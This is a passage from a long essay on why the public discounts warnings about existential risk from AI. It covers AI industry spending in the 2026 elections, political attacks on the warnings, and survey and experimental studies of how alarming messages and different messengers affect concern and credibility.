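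Some false claims are still easy to identify. Baum quotes Pinker as saying that, as far as he knew, nobody was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can reason across many subjects). A survey had counted 45 such projects, including one at Pinker's university. But Baum accepts that Pinker may not have known about them, so the mistake isn't evidence of a campaign.

### Money in the 2026 elections

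There is far more evidence of political spending now than in 2018. In August 2025 AI investors launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* puts its funding at $125 million, from donors who include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. According to The Next Web's *AI companies are spending hundreds of millions on the midterms* (2026), the network wants a national framework for AI that would override state laws.

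Its main opponent is Public First Action (not the London polling firm Public First), which supports more government oversight. Scripps News reports that the group has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Some of its other donors are anonymous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

By late June, groups that favoured safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on the elections, compared with $22 million by groups that favoured lighter rules, according to Fortune (2026). But Leading the Future had about $31 million left in July, and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) describes the safety groups as far behind in fundraising.

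Much of the advertising had nothing to do with AI. The *Los Angeles Times* describes one advertisement that quoted Trump's praise for a Utah Republican and another that praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies.

An exception was the campaign against Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires large AI companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Leading the Future's Democratic committee spent over $8 million against him, and he lost his primary in June. Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* describes an early advertisement saying that letting "dysfunctional bureaucrats" regulate AI would "crush innovation", cost jobs and fail to keep people safe.

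Even this advertisement did not claim that AI systems were certain to stay under control, so a voter could believe all of it and still expect AI to end humanity. Leading the Future (2025) likewise said that the national rules it wanted would "protect users, families, and communities". The spending is therefore good evidence that wealthy people in the industry oppose state regulation, but not that they ran a campaign of denial like the tobacco companies'.

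The money may matter more for its effect on politicians. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for regulation, says the network wanted to "intimidate" lawmakers into keeping quiet about AI safety, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. If they did keep quiet, voters would hear less about the danger and might give it lower priority, even if nobody argued that it was unreal. Haworth is describing an opponent's motive, and her remark doesn't show how many politicians gave in.

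### Whether the spending changed minds

Election results are a poor guide to whether the money persuaded anyone, because a group can achieve a high success rate by backing favourites. In the primaries, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won when CNBC reported on them, and Bores was the only one of Public First Action's 11 to lose. The Daily Caller News Foundation, citing *Wired*, says that Leading the Future gave most of its money to candidates who were already likely to win, and that most of its candidates in close races lost in November.

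The spending may even have helped the other side. The Straits Times' *US midterms* suggests that the large sums from Elon Musk, the cryptocurrency industry and AI donors motivated opponents in some races. It also lists other reasons for the Republican defeats, including the cost of living, the war in Iran and the usual losses for a president's party. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) says that industry spending made AI a more visible issue, which a campaign meant to keep people calm would presumably try to avoid.

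In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres crucial or a major factor in their choice. The question combined the two, so the result doesn't show how many voters cared about AI escaping control. Someone who voted against a data centre because of electricity bills would give the same answer as someone who feared extinction.

None of these results measures belief in AI risk. The Annenberg surveys come closer because they measured Americans' general outlook on AI, which hardly changed between early 2026 and the summer, while the two sides together spent tens of millions of dollars. The spending may have had no effect on opinion, or the two sides' efforts may have cancelled out. To find out which, researchers would need to compare similar voters who did and did not see the advertisements.

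### Trump's "hoax"

President Trump attacked the warnings much more directly than the advertisements did. On 14 September 2026, two days after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports that he compared the warnings to warnings about climate change, which he also calls a hoax, and said that only China was happy about efforts to limit AI.

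In another post, quoted in Salon's *“Hoax”: Trump dismisses AI concerns among bipartisan calls for regulation* (2026), he mocked the idea that "robots will be marching into our cities". Films depict the danger this way, but researchers make a different argument.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, offered a milder reading, saying Trump meant only that people were not all going to be dead in ten years, according to Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*. Many who give the warnings would accept that forecast. But a hoax is a deliberate deception, so to call the warnings a hoax is to accuse the people who give them of lying, and a forecast of survival doesn't support that accusation.

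Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed with Trump during a telephone call that there was too much alarm about AI. Nvidia sells chips for data centres, so Huang has as clear a financial interest in calming people about AI as Anthropic's staff may have in alarming them. These interests do not show that either side is insincere.

The president and the industry did not always act together, though. In 2025 a person familiar with Trump's thinking told NBC News that Leading the Future's decision to hire a Democratic strategist was "a slap in the face". The companies also disagreed with each other and even internally. OpenAI's president funded the effort to override state laws, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly supported a slower pace and said that American competitive pressure should not justify recklessness.

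### Attacks on the people who warn

Critics can also discredit a warning by attacking the person who gives it. The advertisement against Bores said that groups funded by the "convicted felon Sam Bankman-Fried" supported him, which Popular Information calls inaccurate. Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had given money to groups in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often prioritize preventing extinction. Bores had received donations from people associated with that movement, which is a much weaker connection than the one the advertisement claimed.

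Trump attacked the trustworthiness of people who warn about AI, rather than their expertise, by questioning their loyalty. In a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’*, he called them revolutionaries for "a Bad and Evil Cause". He predicted that they would turn out to be working for people who did not have America's interests at heart, but he didn't name those people in the post.

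People worried about AI have also considered personal criticism. Baum suggested that spreading a message such as "Steven Pinker is unenlightened about AI" might be productive, because scholars want to protect their reputations. He thought this was fair only for clear errors, and warned that it could damage relationships and make the critic look hostile. This is milder than accusing someone of disloyalty, but it also encourages an audience to judge the speaker.

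### The charge that donors pay for alarm

David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative view of AI, according to *The Philadelphia Inquirer* (2026). Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes about technology and the media, has tried to document the network behind the warnings. She traced more than $1 billion in philanthropic funding for work to study or reduce existential risk from AI, according to *Briefly*'s summary of a *Fortune* article. Much of it came from a few donors in the effective altruism movement, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee.

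Not all of this money pays for persuasion. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) reports that Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's grant-making organisation, directed $336 million to AI safety research. Weiss-Blatt's map also includes hundreds of separate bodies, from university laboratories to blogs. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune (2025) that these bodies were far from the single machine Sacks describes.

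The strongest evidence of influence comes from Washington. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. An organisation called Horizon ran the fellowships. Fortune (2023) reported that critics feared the network behind the fellows was steering Washington towards long-term risks. According to The New American, Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that Horizon was a separate organisation and that Open Philanthropy had no say in choosing or placing fellows. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. He did not say how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy.

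Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) quotes another part of Politico's report, about grants to RAND. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million for work on biological dangers. RAND's chief executive, who could decide how to spend both grants, also joined the trust that helps oversee Anthropic.

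Critics also allege that the network profits from the rules it promotes. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, and the AI researcher Deborah Raji argued that the licences Open Philanthropy favoured would entrench the few large companies able to obtain them. Whether a rule favours large companies depends on its terms. The RAISE Act, for example, doesn't burden small competitors because it applies only to companies with more than $100 million in revenue. Anthropic says that good governance requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself. The charge also conflicts with Trump's claim that strong regulation would bankrupt the executives who were asking for it, since a rule that bankrupted Anthropic would not benefit it.

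The critics extend the charge to the media, including paid partnerships with online video creators. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a fiercely partisan article, objects to Tarbell, an organisation that pays the salaries of journalists covering AI at outlets such as NBC News and the *Los Angeles Times*. It says a significant part of Tarbell's money comes from Open Philanthropy. A salary could influence which stories a reporter pursues even if everything they write is true, so readers have good reason to want such funding disclosed.

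But funding does not determine what everyone at an institution says. Vermeer, who called extinction percentages "prophecies", works at RAND and published his criticism in the *Los Angeles Times*, so two organisations named in these accusations helped spread the sceptics' case.

An Open Philanthropy grant-maker also disputes how much its staff rely on publicity, writing in *lukeprog's quick takes* that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks came from dozens of people working behind the scenes for years. This is a fair reply to Sacks, who accuses the network of turning consumers against AI, but a weaker one to Politico, which reported on influence behind the scenes.

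The funding figures don't show that donors caused the public's unease. People have other reasons to dislike AI, such as the threat to jobs. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) attributes opposition to data centres more to electricity bills than to abstract fears. Sponsored videos may have persuaded some viewers, but the amount a donor spent doesn't show how many.

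Weiss-Blatt also accuses the media of false balance, a fault Baum found in coverage of tobacco. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (Weiss-Blatt, 2026), she objects to a film that puts the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li beside Yudkowsky, whom she describes as a writer of *Harry Potter* fan fiction. Giving two sides equal time misleads an audience only if the evidence clearly favours one of them, as it did on smoking. Neither Weiss-Blatt nor her opponents can point to a consensus on existential risk from AI that would justify leaving the other side out.

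### Whether opinion has split by party

Organised efforts to spread doubt about climate change worked best on people whose politics already inclined them to doubt it. Baum notes that those who reject climate science mostly think government regulation of industry is bad. People who oppose limits on emissions tend to doubt the danger, although someone could accept that the planet is warming and still oppose those limits.

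Trump's posts could encourage the same pattern for AI. indy100's *Trump calls AI concerns a 'hoax'* quotes one in which he blamed the "AI Hoax" on Democrats and likened it to their warnings about global warming. But AI did not start out as a party issue. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) cites a Pew survey in which nearly identical shares of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The gap between Trump's and Harris's voters in Politico's September poll was also modest. Neither survey can show how the posts affected opinion, because Pew published its results ten months before Trump first used the word "hoax" and Politico's polling ended the day after he did.

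Politicians have not split neatly along party lines either. The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders planned a joint event with Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, to call for human control of AI. Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that Public First Action had announced $15 million to help a dozen Republican members of Congress. Leading the Future has supported candidates from both parties.

The November elections gave Democrats more reason to make AI a party issue. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and that several Democrats won after campaigning on unease about data centres. Those campaigns were largely about the industry's power and its effect on local communities. A Republican and a Democrat who disagree about a data centre may still agree about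 whether AI could escape human control.

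## What alarming messages do to concern and credibility

Unlike the elections of 2026, experiments can isolate the effect of a message. Researchers give a message to people picked at random, give the others a different message or none, and compare the groups' answers. Several teams have tested warnings about AI this way or similarly. Their results help test the first two explanations of dismissal, which both imply that an alarming message can backfire. If it does, people who read one should end up less worried about AI than people who didn't.

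### A frightening article and a hopeful one

For her master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger compared articles about AI risk written in different tones. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups, one of which read no article. The other three read that AI was advancing rapidly and could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping control. One version covered only the dangers. This was a fear appeal, a message that tries to persuade by arousing fear of a stated danger. Another version stressed promising efforts to reduce the dangers, and a mixed version moved from fear to hope.

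Participants then rated the existential risk from AI on a scale from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). The frightening article raised the ratings most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Of those who read the frightening article, 9% chose the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who chose the lowest rating was a third of the control group's. If the article had made many readers scoff at the danger, that share should have been higher than in the control group.

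But readers also found the frightening article less credible than the others. An article can lose credibility and still raise concern because it affects the reader in two ways at once:

1. It frightens her, and the more frightened she is, the greater she judges the danger to be.
2. It makes her trust the article less, perhaps because she suspects that a writer with only bad news is exaggerating, so she gives its claims less weight.
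3. Her final rating depends on which effect is larger.

Suppose a frightening article makes a reader 2 points more afraid than a hopeful one would, and each point of fear raises her rating of the risk by 0.4 points. Fear then adds 0.8 points to her rating. If she also finds the frightening article 1 point less credible, and each point of lost credibility lowers her rating by 0.3, the net increase is 0.5. If she found it 3 points less credible, her rating would end up 0.1 points lower than if she had read the hopeful article. These figures are invented, but Roniger found that fear was the main influence and that lower credibility partly cancelled its effect.

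The evidence for the two separate effects is weaker than the evidence for the overall result. People were randomly assigned an article to read, but not how frightened they felt or how much they believed it. Someone who already feared AI may have found the article both frightening and convincing. Roniger also wrote the articles and acknowledges that they differ in more than tone. She advises caution because she tested many things without firm hypotheses.

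The most effective tone depended on what the message was for. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, like the one that regulates medicines. The hopeful article increased it slightly more than the others, but the difference could be due to chance. Its readers found it more credible and were more confident that regulation would work. The frightening article increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most, and readers who felt hopeful were less likely to support a pause. The hopeful and frightening articles both made people slightly more likely to say they would read or talk about the subject.

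An experiment like this one can't detect whether people would refuse to engage with a message. Roniger's participants had agreed to take part and were given an article, whereas someone who sees an alarming headline at home can ignore it. Her results therefore count against the idea that people disbelieve an argument because it is frightening, but not against the idea that a silly headline stops them from reading the article.

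### Other texts

Other studies have also found that warnings raise concern, although those with the simplest designs probably exaggerate the effect. In *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, Georgiadis (2023) questioned 500 people before and after they read an article or watched a video. The material included a CNN clip about Hawking's warning and a 500-word explanation from the news site Vox. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

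The study had no control group, so some of the rise may have come from participants guessing what the researcher wanted to hear. Georgiadis also reports that awareness increased in 40% of participants, who either moved AI up their list of possible causes of extinction or added it. But she grouped people who moved AI down the list with those who didn't move it, so even random changes would have counted as increased awareness in some participants. She did the study for the Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of this danger. She didn't test how long the effect lasted.

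Wilson, who also favours more public outreach, ran a pilot study in which people read a three-minute article about superintelligence. Afterwards, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks. This evidence is weaker still, because people are poor judges of how much an article has changed their minds, and asking them encourages them to say that it has.

A larger experiment, published in the journal *Science Communication* in 2025, had a control group but did not focus on extinction. In May 2024 the researchers surveyed 3,165 Americans. Some read a mock news article of about 400 words on AI's benefits for jobs, health care, public safety and education, and others read one on its risks in the same areas. The control group read only a definition of AI. The experiment tested framing, which means presenting a subject so that some aspects stand out more than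 others.

The article about risks had the larger effect. On seven-point scales, it made people's expectations of AI's impact 0.80 points more negative and lowered support for developing AI by 0.67. The article about benefits improved expectations by 0.40 and raised support by 0.24. Reading about risks also increased support for federal regulation by 0.21, while reading about benefits did not reduce it. However, reading about risks also lowered people's faith in science to solve problems by 0.22.

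The two groups of readers may also have been more patient than the control group, because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to skip. The length of the warning may matter too. In an earlier experiment, Bingaman and colleagues (2021) used a single sentence, with pictures, to warn that AI might end humanity. Support for developing AI was 55% among people who saw the warning and 58% among people who saw no message.

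Concrete detail also seems to increase concern. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment led by Tabi Ward with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each person read a short story about one danger, such as deepfakes or AI-designed chemical weapons. Some stories followed a single victim and others gave statistics. Every story increased concern, but those about a single victim increased it significantly more. The victim didn't have to be real, since the most compelling story was about an imaginary person harmed by a nerve agent.

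Ward and her colleagues believe the stories about individuals worked because they were more vivid. But according to a caption in the post, readers found those stories less vivid, so that explanation needs checking. The experiment also measured concern rather than understanding. One reader objected that concern is a poor target unless people come to believe something true, and the *Terminator* films are as vivid as any story about AI.

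### Whether human-like language matters

Many critics of AI coverage object to its wording as well as its images. They argue that saying a model "thinks" or "decides" encourages people to imagine that it has a mind. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such wording changes what readers believe.

The researchers recruited 900 Americans and analysed the answers of the 815 who passed a reading test. Most read seven or eight pages of neutral explanation about either language models or the systems that recommend films and products. Depending on the version, they read that nobody fully understood how the models "think" or that nobody fully understood the mechanisms behind them. Before and after reading, participants answered questions about responsibility for harm, loss of control, jobs, safety testing and AI's overall effect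 on society.

The wording made little or no difference. When Hou and colleagues analysed the two technologies together, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the last. This suggests that replacing every "thinks" with a more careful phrase would have little immediate effect on a reader's opinion of AI. The result doesn't rule out a gradual effect over years of reading. It also provides little evidence about the effect of headlines predicting a robot uprising, because the texts in the study were sober explanations.

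A separate group of 97 people read published articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence for these changes, not their size, using Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the results. The results on society were about 147,000 times more probable if views had changed than if they hadn't, and those on testing were about 37 times more probable.

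The evidence was inconclusive on loss of control, the question closest to the researchers' warning. The analysis of this group also had no comparison group, and participants answered different questions about control and testing before and after reading. Some of the apparent change in confidence about testing could therefore come from the change in questions. People may have learned from the articles that AI was dangerous without becoming much more convinced that it could escape control.

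### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics accept that warnings about extinction raise concern but object that people then worry about the wrong danger. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature*, which urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords also warned that apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. Its committee added that catastrophic risks were less likely but could not be ruled out.

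If these critics are right about individuals, someone who has just read about extinction should care less about biased decisions or job losses. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Each treatment group saw five headlines with short introductions about existential risk, present harms or AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across topics.

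Headlines about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The next table shows how the same headlines affected views of present harms. Participants rated whether AI could cause those harms, how likely they were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

| Study (2024) | Participants | AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | Impact of present harms (1–10) |
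|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 3,000 American | +0.18 | – | – |
| May | 1,500 American, 1,500 British | – | +0.36 | −0.42 |
| June | 4,800 American | +0.12 | +0.07 | +0.11 |

Only one of the six changes was in the direction critics predicted. In the May study, people who read about extinction thought present harms would have less impact if they happened. Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses across the three studies, so some results were bound to look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the usual standard of significance. It did not appear again in June, when the result was compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. The May drop may have been chance, or it may have been related to the British participants, whom the June study left out.

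The paper's title therefore slightly overstates the result. Hoes is more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems. People in every group still thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

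A rating scale also lets participants give both dangers a 10, whereas newspaper space and parliamentary time are limited. Suppose a newspaper prints ten stories about AI each week, and three stories about extinction replace three about biased decisions. Its readers may care about bias as much as before while learning less about it. If the newspaper adds the three extinction stories to the original ten, readers lose no coverage of bias. To find out which happens, researchers would have to count news stories, research grants and bills over several years.

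*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It accepts that the experiments count against the idea that individuals are simply distracted, but says they leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

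Talk of extinction distracts from present harms only if it causes them to get less attention. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines a common version of the distraction argument, in which such talk leads to hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. It suggests that ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the worry about extinction. Similarly, Open Philanthropy's grants for AI safety research took money away from work on present harms only if its donors would otherwise have funded that work.

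### Whether to say "extinction" at all

Campaigners who fear extinction from AI disagree about whether to say so. Trippenbach and colleagues think campaigns should begin with harms that people already recognise. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a politician.

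Messages about jobs did best overall, and those about children were also highly effective. Existential risk came last and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 put it fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues also point to Google searches for "AI regulation", which stayed close to zero after the open letters about catastrophe and rose in August 2025, when the press was reporting on suicides linked to chatbots.

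The result is compatible with Roniger's because this method only ranks messages against each other. Someone who finds all four messages persuasive still has to choose one as the weakest. A warning about extinction could rank last and still make people more worried than they would be without a warning.

The ranking also doesn't reliably predict what people will do. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the overall score for mental health.

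The strategy depends on anger about chatbots and children leading to rules that also reduce the risk of catastrophe, such as safety tests before release, independent audits and legal liability. Trippenbach and colleagues hope it will, but admit that it might lead only to age limits on chatbots. Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public over AI. They share the fear of extinction, so they had no reason to want warnings about it to fail, though their employer benefits if campaigners believe that messages need research.

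Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) with Yudkowsky, gives the opposite advice in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He thinks that if speakers seem embarrassed to believe that AI could kill everyone, listeners will treat the belief as embarrassing. He recalls a dinner at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried about superintelligence wiping people out, perhaps starting within three years.

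Soares also argues that a mild request can make a grave warning less believable. He advised the drafters of SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, to be much more explicit about extinction. The bill more or less asked companies for annual safety reports, and he thinks people find it "fishy" when someone who expects everyone to die asks for reports. The legislature weakened the bill before passing it, and the governor vetoed it. A friend of Soares who helped draft the bill concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that it had been too timid. He concedes that the veto fits both views.

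The two sides are partly answering different questions. Trippenbach and colleagues ask what would make large numbers of people sign petitions, while Soares mostly describes conversations with officials and other influential people. They disagree more directly about trustworthiness. If an audience senses that a campaigner who talks about jobs is really worried about extinction, it may trust her less on both subjects, though none of these experiments tested that.

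Roniger's results partly support each side. Her frightening article lost credibility, which is a reason for restraint. But her hopeful article also contained the warning that AI could cause a catastrophe, and readers found it more credible. Speakers may therefore be able to state the danger plainly without dwelling on it. Soares would probably agree, since he says that by courage he means the content of a message, not its tone, and that arrogance can cause a backlash.

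### The reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares took the blunt approach in their 2025 book, whose title is also its main claim. In his essay, written before the book came out, Soares cited its endorsements as evidence that people are ready to hear about the danger. He and Yudkowsky had approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one said he had no time. People they reached through distant personal connections, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, also responded well.

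Soares acknowledges that this evidence is selective. Few celebrities replied to cold emails, and most people working in AI and most elected officials declined to comment, though some officials praised the book in private. An endorsement may also mean only that the subject deserves discussion. Soares also had an interest in promoting the book, which the essay ends by asking readers to preorder. Even so, the endorsements surprised the friend who had helped draft SB 1047, although he was still not sure that a bolder bill would have done better at the time.

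The book did reach a wide audience. A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, also called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes it as a *New York Times* bestseller. The post describes all the reviews, positive and negative, as useful in some way, except the one in *The New York Times*. That reviewer complained that the book never defines "superintelligence", which it does on page 4, and so had not engaged with the argument.

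Other critics did engage with the book. *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier's review in *Asterisk*, says that roughly the first two-thirds of the book retell a story its authors' circle had worked out online by 2008. Many more researchers have since taken up AI safety, and plenty of them don't share MIRI's view of the problem. The review shows that people can take the danger seriously and still reject the book's certainty.

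In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) rejects much more. He argues that nobody has observed what the book's conclusion depends on, such as AI that keeps improving itself or misalignment that people can't correct, and that a bubble in AI investment has inflated the claims. His evidence ends in 2025, before the break-ins of summer 2026, but those incidents demonstrated neither sustained self-improvement nor uncorrectable misalignment.

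By August 2026, technical researchers had also taken up the book's claim. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) restates it as four narrower claims that must all be true, including that current techniques can produce superintelligence and that the first fatal mistake would be final. Readers can dispute each claim separately, as they can with Carlsmith's six steps. The book's blunt title clearly did not prevent serious criticism, but reviewers and academics read books as part of their work, so their response is weak evidence about people who saw the title and did not read the book.

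The book's effect on the wider public is harder to establish. Soares saw a real chance that politicians, journalists and "your neighbor" would take extinction seriously by the end of 2025. But the following year, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's podcast *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* introduced him as someone who had kept going after everyone else moved on. The polls fall somewhere between the two. In the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys, unprompted awareness rose between April 2024 and December 2025. The book came out during that period, but so did much other news about AI, and the surveys don't show what led people to their answers.

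Supporters of the book report more success with officials. *Today might be my last birthday*, by a campaigner, says that the endorsements and scientists' public statements have made it much easier to get people's attention. *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* presents the book and its publicity as a small sign that MIRI can succeed at something new. Both accounts come from people with causes to promote, and neither compares the book with a quieter campaign. The book's keenest audiences can't settle the question either, since people at a Harvard event about it in March 2026 already put the risk at 50% on average before anyone spoke, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

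## Which messengers people believe

Yudkowsky and Soares collected endorsements for their book because readers judge a warning partly by who supports it. An endorsement helps most when readers find the endorser credible, meaning they think the person knows the subject and will speak honestly about it. Most public warnings about AI have come from four kinds of messenger, and each kind is weak on at least one of these two points.

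| Messenger | Expertise | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | Usually have no training in AI | Usually have no stake in AI companies, though audiences may suspect them of wanting attention |
| Independent scientists | Understand the technology, but may not have seen the newest systems | Have no product to sell, though some depend on grants for work on AI risk |
| Company leaders | Know the newest systems and their own companies' plans | Stand to gain or lose money depending on what the public believes |
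| Employees who resign | Recently worked on the newest systems, but may have seen only part of a company | Give up pay to speak freely, but may have ties to campaigners |

Some people fit more than one row. Musk is a celebrity who also runs an AI company, and Hinton worked for Google before he became an independent critic.

### Three signed statements

Campaigners can combine scientists and famous people by asking them to sign the same statement. The scientists supply expertise and the famous names attract attention, but opponents can focus on whichever signatory is easiest to attack.

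In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies, in an open letter, to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, so supporters could say that leading researchers were worried. Elon Musk signed too, but he set up his own AI company, xAI, the same year, and critics suspected that he had wanted time to catch up. Pranksters added false names. The list briefly included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who said he hadn't signed and disagreed with the letter's premise.

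Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) quotes it as saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It included no particular policy, so people who disagreed about a pause could all sign it. Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed. Supporters took the executives' signatures as an admission from the people who knew the technology best. Critics asked why the executives kept building AI, and suspected that they wanted rules that would burden smaller competitors.

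In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Hinton and Bengio signed again, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not. Other signatories included Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser. Supporters could point to Bannon and Rice as evidence that the concern crossed party lines. But many headlines began with Harry and Meghan, who have no expertise in AI, so people who read only the headline might have thought the statement was a celebrity cause.

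### Why some Americans disagreed

After the one-sentence statement came out, the research organisation Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. To find out why people disagreed, it then showed the statement to 1,101 other Americans and asked them to explain their response. Its researchers sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into themes, and an explanation could count under more than one:

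- other problems matter more: 36%
- AI won't cause extinction: 23%
- AI isn't a threat yet: 22%
- people will keep AI under control: 9%
- AI has benefits: 9%
- AI isn't capable of it, for instance because it has no feelings: 5%
- the idea is science fiction: 3%

Respondents most often objected to the priority the warning gave AI risk, rather than to its truth. The wording may have encouraged this, since placing AI beside nuclear war invites readers to compare the two. Respondents below the median age of 30 raised this objection more often than older ones (43% compared with 28%), and many of them mentioned climate change.

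Only about ten people dismissed the idea as science fiction. This is evidence against the view that films are the main reason people reject the warnings, at least among those who have read a sober warning. It isn't conclusive because, as Rethink Priorities points out, people don't always know what has shaped their opinions. Distrust of the signatories wasn't one of the main themes, but the question was about the statement, not the people who signed it.

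A reader of the study wrote that most people who warn about AI are "nerdy white men" and that audiences may look for someone like themselves. Rethink Priorities replied that its surveys didn't fit this idea, because women were more likely than men to expect harm from AI and to support a pause.

### Endorsements in other fields

An experiment on which messengers people believe about AI risk would only need to attribute the same warning to different sources, as Hovland and Weiss did with an article on atomic submarines. Research on other subjects gives some idea of the likely results.

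The closest evidence on celebrity messengers comes from marketing. In 2017 Johannes Knoll and Jörg Matthes combined 46 studies of celebrity endorsements, with 10,357 participants in total. The effects ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, and depended heavily on how well the celebrity matched the thing endorsed. Celebrity endorsements were also less effective than seals of quality or awards. If the same is true of warnings about AI, a computer scientist's signature on a statement should persuade more people than a celebrity's, though the celebrity may be the reason they hear about it. Choosing a product is very different from judging a risk of extinction, so this is only a rough guide.

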